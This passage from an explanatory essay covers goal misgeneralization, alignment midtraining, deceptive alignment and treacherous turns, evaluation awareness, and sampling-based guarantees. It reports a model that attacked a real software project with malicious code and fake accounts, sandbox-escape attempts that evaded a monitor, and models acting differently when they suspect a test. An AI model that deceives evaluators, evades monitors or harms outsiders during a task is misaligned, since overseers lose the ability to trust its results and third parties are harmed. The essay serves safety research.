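"Goal" may be just a convenient description of what these agents do. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with models that internally represent an objective and search for actions that score well on it. They concede that behaviour alone is weak evidence of such an objective, since even a bottle cap can be said to optimise for behaving like a bottle cap. Shah and colleagues deliberately require only that the agent's behaviour solves some task well, not that the agent has an inner goal.

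Langosco and colleagues make the description testable by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that it is pursuing some reward or that it is following a fixed rule without any goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability above 99.9% that an agent was goal-directed if it reliably went to the goal's former location. The probability was 7% for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

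Another test is whether attributing goals to agents helps to predict their behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and the others on two in succession. The researchers then tested every agent in 276 environments, each offering a choice between a different pair of objects from a set of 24. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

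The agents mostly chose consistently between such objects, though nothing in training required it. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score based on three quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes "goal" a useful summary of what the agents will do in new situations, though it doesn't show that they represent goals internally.

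Goals learned early also persisted. After training on a second object, agents still favoured features of the first, even those the second lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about the second object's new features. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the agent offered a yellow gem and a red line had chosen by colour. Which feature matters most seems to depend on details of the network and the task. Brown and Young used one network architecture and trained each agent only once, so their results may not carry over to other systems.

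### When the first stage is human writing

All these agents learned only in toy environments. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may already have a good representation of what people mean by "get the coin". Pretraining could therefore favour the intended goal over its proxies.

It can also supply unwanted associations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a grid world always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but keys with no function in the task also influenced where it went. The paper's tentative explanation is that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

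In real cases, it is hard to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal or the reward was faulty. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training consisted mostly of innocent questions, for which "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" lead to the same answers. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, which would mean the reward was at fault.

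Some developers use alignment midtraining to try to influence directly which goal a model learns. This means continuing pretraining on documents about how the model should behave. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, 2026) invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can follow a charter of egalitarian rules that never mention cost, or it can pick the cheapest crew. The researchers used two copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. They trained one on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of text about dispatchers who follow the charter, and the other on the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and maximising profit always led to the same choice.

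On new cases where the motives conflicted, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The two copies had identical final training but pursued opposite goals because of the earlier documents.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposing motive. The charter copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter copy still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an interview would not have revealed the change.

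Baines and colleagues take this as a sign that midtraining is brittle. But those 164 examples were the only ones that showed what to do when the motives conflict, so it is reasonable for a learner to weight them heavily. They play the same role as the 2% of CoinRun levels with a randomly placed coin. Adding a few correct examples of this kind may be an efficient way to establish a goal, though a few mistaken ones may be enough to spoil it.

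A harder test examined whether midtraining can teach rules that later training never demonstrates. In this experiment, the final examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two rules without showing any model following them. Most of these results come from a single training run in one simple setting, and AI companies may have better methods. Baines and colleagues also review other studies, whose results differ on how well the benefits last. Developers therefore can't assume that pretraining has favoured the intended goal, even though it can.

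For some tasks, nobody can provide the examples that would separate the goals. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These goals lead to different answers only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find, which the engineer can't label reliably. Friedl and colleagues prove that perfect feedback in training cannot guarantee an honest model if the training method doesn't favor any of the models that do equally well on the training distributions over the others. Real training methods have inductive biases, so honesty may still be the more likely outcome. But if the engineer makes mistakes in training that follow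 a learnable pattern, the best-scoring model is one that reproduces them.

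## Rare disasters, models that recognise tests, and guarantees beyond i.i.d. data

Deployment often breaks the i.i.d. assumption, but there are learning theories that do not need it. Some guarantee few errors on any sequence of inputs, however much the inputs change. GreaterWrong's *Distributional Shifts*, an entry in a wiki written by alignment researchers, argues that such a guarantee would not remove the worry about systems with unintended goals.

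Its example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting a sequence, such as a string of zeros and ones. The method starts with every computer program that could generate a sequence and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It discards programs that contradict the data, then predicts whichever next symbol has more of the remaining weight behind it. No computer can run it in full, because there are infinitely many programs. In theory, though, the method doesn't need i.i.d. data. It requires only that some program generates the sequence, and that program can include any change over time. Training and deployment are earlier and later parts of one sequence, so distribution shift doesn't strictly apply.

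### Few mistakes, at any time

The halving algorithm applies the same principle to a finite list of hypotheses. Suppose there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) hypotheses, each of which gives a yes-or-no answer to every question, and one is always right. The learner gives the answer that most of the remaining hypotheses give, then learns the right answer and discards every hypothesis that was wrong. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, the majority was wrong, so it discards at least half of the remaining hypotheses. After 20 mistakes, only the correct one is left. The learner therefore makes at most 20 mistakes on any sequence of questions, even if an adversary chooses them.

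Solomonoff induction has a similar bound. If a k-bit program generates the sequence, its weight stays at 2⁻ᵏ, while each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, so there can be at most k mistakes.

Neither bound limits when the mistakes come. Suppose 600,000 of the hypotheses agree with the correct one on the first million questions, then all get the next question wrong. They form a majority throughout, so the learner answers a million questions correctly and fails the one after. That is only one of the twenty mistakes allowed. But if that question was whether to shut down an overheating reactor, the learner would correct itself too late, despite its excellent average.

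GreaterWrong uses the term "treacherous turn" for a hypothesis imitating a good one until a wrong answer would be catastrophic. Errors have serious consequences in use but not in training, so a hypothesis that can detect the difference could behave well only while errors are harmless. This shows that a treacherous turn is possible, but not that it is likely. A program that copies the right one and later departs from it usually needs extra bits to specify the departure, and ten extra bits reduce its weight about a thousandfold. Such programs would matter most if a short description, like a compact goal, produced both the good behaviour and the departure.

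### When retraining and random checks suffice

If no single mistake matters much, limiting the number of mistakes is enough to keep the total harm small. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls such situations low-stakes. If the halving algorithm makes at most 20 mistakes and each costs $10, the total loss is at most $200, however many questions follow. Developers can also keep retraining a system on its recent cases, so that after a distribution shift it makes some mistakes, adapts and does well again. Retraining works for a spam filter, provided someone notices and corrects misfiled messages before much harm accumulates.

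A developer can also test a system on its real work. Suppose a chatbot answers a million requests in a month, and experts check 10,000 of the answers. If those answers are chosen at random, Hoeffding's margin of 1.4 percentage points applies to that month's error rate, whatever the training data looked like. Training data that resembles deployment still helps to keep the error rate low.

The checks must be unpredictable, or the system could behave well only on the answers that experts will see. The experts must also be able to recognise a wrong answer, which the engineer in the earlier example could not do for subtle flaws in code. Even then, the result is an average for a past month. If exactly one of the million answers is disastrous, the sample has a 1% chance of including it, and a check after someone has acted on the answer can't undo the damage. Checking every dangerous action beforehand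 would avoid the sampling problem, but someone would have to know which ones are dangerous.

So neither remedy covers irreversible errors that nobody catches in time, or errors that nobody can recognise. Both kinds of error become more worrying if a system behaves well because it recognises that it is being trained or tested.

### Recognising a test

Alignment researchers call a system deceptively aligned if it has an unintended goal, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that training will not change that goal. Once deployed, it pursues the goal. The coin-collecting agent, by contrast, had no understanding of its training, and more varied levels largely corrected its goal misgeneralization. A deceptively aligned system would behave well on those levels too, as long as it recognised them as training.

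Such a system needs some sign that training is over, and developers can't remove every sign, because deployment comes after training. For example, a system could behave well until someone publishes the factors of a certain enormous number. Developers who don't know the factors can't imitate that event in training, so deployment data could still differ from training data in this respect even if it looked i.i.d. in every other.

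Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, creates a similar problem. If every test input contains a recognisable cue and no deployment input does, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 100 percentage points, so a perfect test score is compatible with any error rate in deployment. More test inputs would not help, because they would contain the cue too.

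O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model might exploit its ability to recognise tests. It could underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, or appear safer and more cooperative than it is. But a model can also recognise a test and behave as it would anywhere else, which cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls evaluation invariance. Some models lack this property. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and inducing awareness made it rarer.

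In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties making models easy to oversee are weakening. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

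A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought, so the 96% figure doesn't establish that Mythos 5.2 would behave worse in real use, but it does make good results harder to interpret. If only runs in which the model didn't consider this possibility counted as evidence about deployment, a test of 1,000 runs would supply about 40. By the rule of three, 40 runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 7.5%.

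Anthropic's investigators used tools that examine a model's internal workings to check whether awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. According to cheema, they linked this internal awareness to some concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three recent models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

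### A model that attacked anyway

In at least one serious case, a model misbehaved whether or not the evidence pointed to a simulation. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, it described its targets as simulated.

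In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in October with simulated responses and no internet access. They restarted the model just before it submitted the code, and edited its summary of its earlier work to indicate that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. Even with 16 such edits, the model continued the attack in every run they observed. Yet about four edits were enough that, when asked directly, it usually said an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack to the 16 edits, the model attacked much less often, but still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

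Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. That would be a failure under distribution shift, but they didn't have enough information about the model's training to confirm it. They also found signs of what they call motivated reasoning. For example, the model often treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated.

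In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2%. Later Claude models tried to deliver the code in at most 1% of runs but suspected a test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. The replay was itself a simulation, and the model may not have believed the edits. Still, misbehaviour in a test should be taken seriously even when the model calls the test a simulation, whereas good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment when the model suspects a test.

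Randomly checking real requests avoids this difficulty, but the checker must be able to spot misbehaviour, and that is becoming harder. In another experiment that 凤凰网 describes, the institute let models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach. A monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the researchers had turned off its safeguards.

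### Selecting a policy by its training reward

Training can improve a model's behaviour in one setting and ruin it in another, even if the model does not plan or deceive. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model to show this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned it on multiple-choice science questions, each labelled A or B, to respond as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model responded as each character about half the time.

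The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on that label and fell from 0.40 to 0 on the same questions labelled B. Before the fine-tuning, the model had scored 0.65 on these questions, so it had not lost the ability to answer them. The reward had taught it to respond as Alice almost every time, and Alice refuses questions labelled B. Rewarding correct answers on label B had the opposite effect.

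A simple calculation explains the result. Suppose a model follows policy i with probability wᵢ, and that policy earns an average training reward of rᵢ. If the policies themselves stay fixed, training changes the score that determines each policy's probability at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where r̄ is the model's overall average reward. If Alice earns 0.6 on label A and Bob earns nothing, equal probabilities give an average of 0.3. Alice's score then rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and Bob's falls at the same rate. Performance on label B doesn't enter the formula at all. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that when several policies tie for the highest reward, those with a higher initial probability gain on the others. This is a simple form of inductive bias, since the model's starting point decides between policies that training rewards equally.

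A second experiment used years as labels. The researchers built three policies into the model, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused any from later years. At first the model mostly followed the 2024 policy. Training on 2025 questions made the 2025 policy dominant but did not help with 2026 questions. Training on 2026 questions fixed those, but accuracy on 2027 questions was zero throughout.

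This is a reason for caution about relying on continued retraining, since each round can correct the latest failure without preventing the next. A mistake bound doesn't rule out this pattern, because a learner permitted twenty mistakes could make one a year for twenty years. That might be tolerable when the stakes are low, but in a high-stakes setting a single mistake could be a disaster.

But the researchers had designed all three policies to refuse questions from 2027, so the final zero gives no evidence that ordinary models behave this way. The first experiment's pattern did hold for models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when the researchers replaced the two labels with two different kinds of question. Barzdukas and colleagues found it difficult to make the set-up realistic in several respects at once, and they present their results only as proof that such failures can occur.

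### Sampling requirements as well as examples

In the experiment with Alice and Bob, rewarding correct answers under one label left out the requirement that the model also answer questions under the other. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose looking for such omissions by testing whether success on some requirements extends to others. Ordinary PAC learning concerns one measure of error on one distribution. Their version, Aligned-PAC learning, starts from a distribution of requirements, each with its own measure of error (a loss function), distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable average loss. The aim is to minimise the probability that a randomly drawn requirement is violated.

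They illustrate this with a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. One version might predict human steering on wide, empty roads slightly better than another but respond much worse to rare hazards. It may still have the higher average imitation score because hazards are so rare. If avoiding hazards is a separate requirement with its own examples, good driving on empty roads can't make up for failing it. Designers can also give hazards as much weight as they like, however seldom they occur. This would help with the rare night photographs in the earlier example, if someone thought to include them.

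The first theorem concerns a model that is already fixed. For each requirement, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take the amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds the threshold and square it, counting zero if the requirement is met. All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. The "mis-alignment gap" is the average of these squared violations over all possible requirements, minus their average over the requirements used in training. To estimate the gap to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, a developer needs

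N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² fresh requirements and k = 1/ε examples for each assessment,

both rounded up. With ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is 8 × ln 80 / 0.01, or 3,506, and k is 10. The developer also makes 3,506 random draws from the training requirements, which may repeat, and tests each with 10 new examples. The whole procedure uses 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

These numbers come from Hoeffding's inequality, which also bounds the error of an ordinary held-out test. With 3,506 requirements, it allows an error of 0.025 in each average. Testing each requirement on ten examples can add another 0.025, because chance can make a satisfied requirement look violated. Squared violations are never negative, so these errors don't cancel out. The total error is up to 0.05 for each average and 0.1 for the difference between two averages.

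An error of 0.1 in the gap is large. If the estimated gap is zero, the true gap could still be 0.1, as it would be if the model met every training requirement but failed 10% of all requirements as badly as possible. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 350,563 fresh requirements, with 100 examples each. A better estimator in the paper needs fewer examples in total, but the number of requirements still grows with 1/ε², and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can avoid this in general.

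A pass-or-fail test requires less testing. The developer draws 600 requirements, tests the model on 35 examples of each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold on every requirement. By another theorem in the paper, a model that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 1% of requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing. This is close to the rule of three, with requirements in place of individual trials, but the test needs about twice as many requirements as the rule would need trials, because 35 examples may fail to reveal a violation.

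Both guarantees assume that the requirements are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which is the i.i.d. assumption applied to requirements. Hundreds of near-identical requirements would provide little more evidence than one, like test items from a single template. If developers change the model in response to the results, they need new requirements to retest it. And if the model can recognise a requirement's examples as a test, the results give no assurance about real use.

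Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a model must train on before it can be expected to satisfy new ones. They offer a training method that shifts focus to whichever requirements the model is failing, but its guarantee covers only the training requirements, and only if each round of training succeeds well enough. They also leave open how to build a distribution of requirements that faithfully represents what people want. An AI system could help write the requirements, but it might share blind spots with the model under test. If it misses an important requirement, drawing more requirements from the distribution won't supply the missing one.
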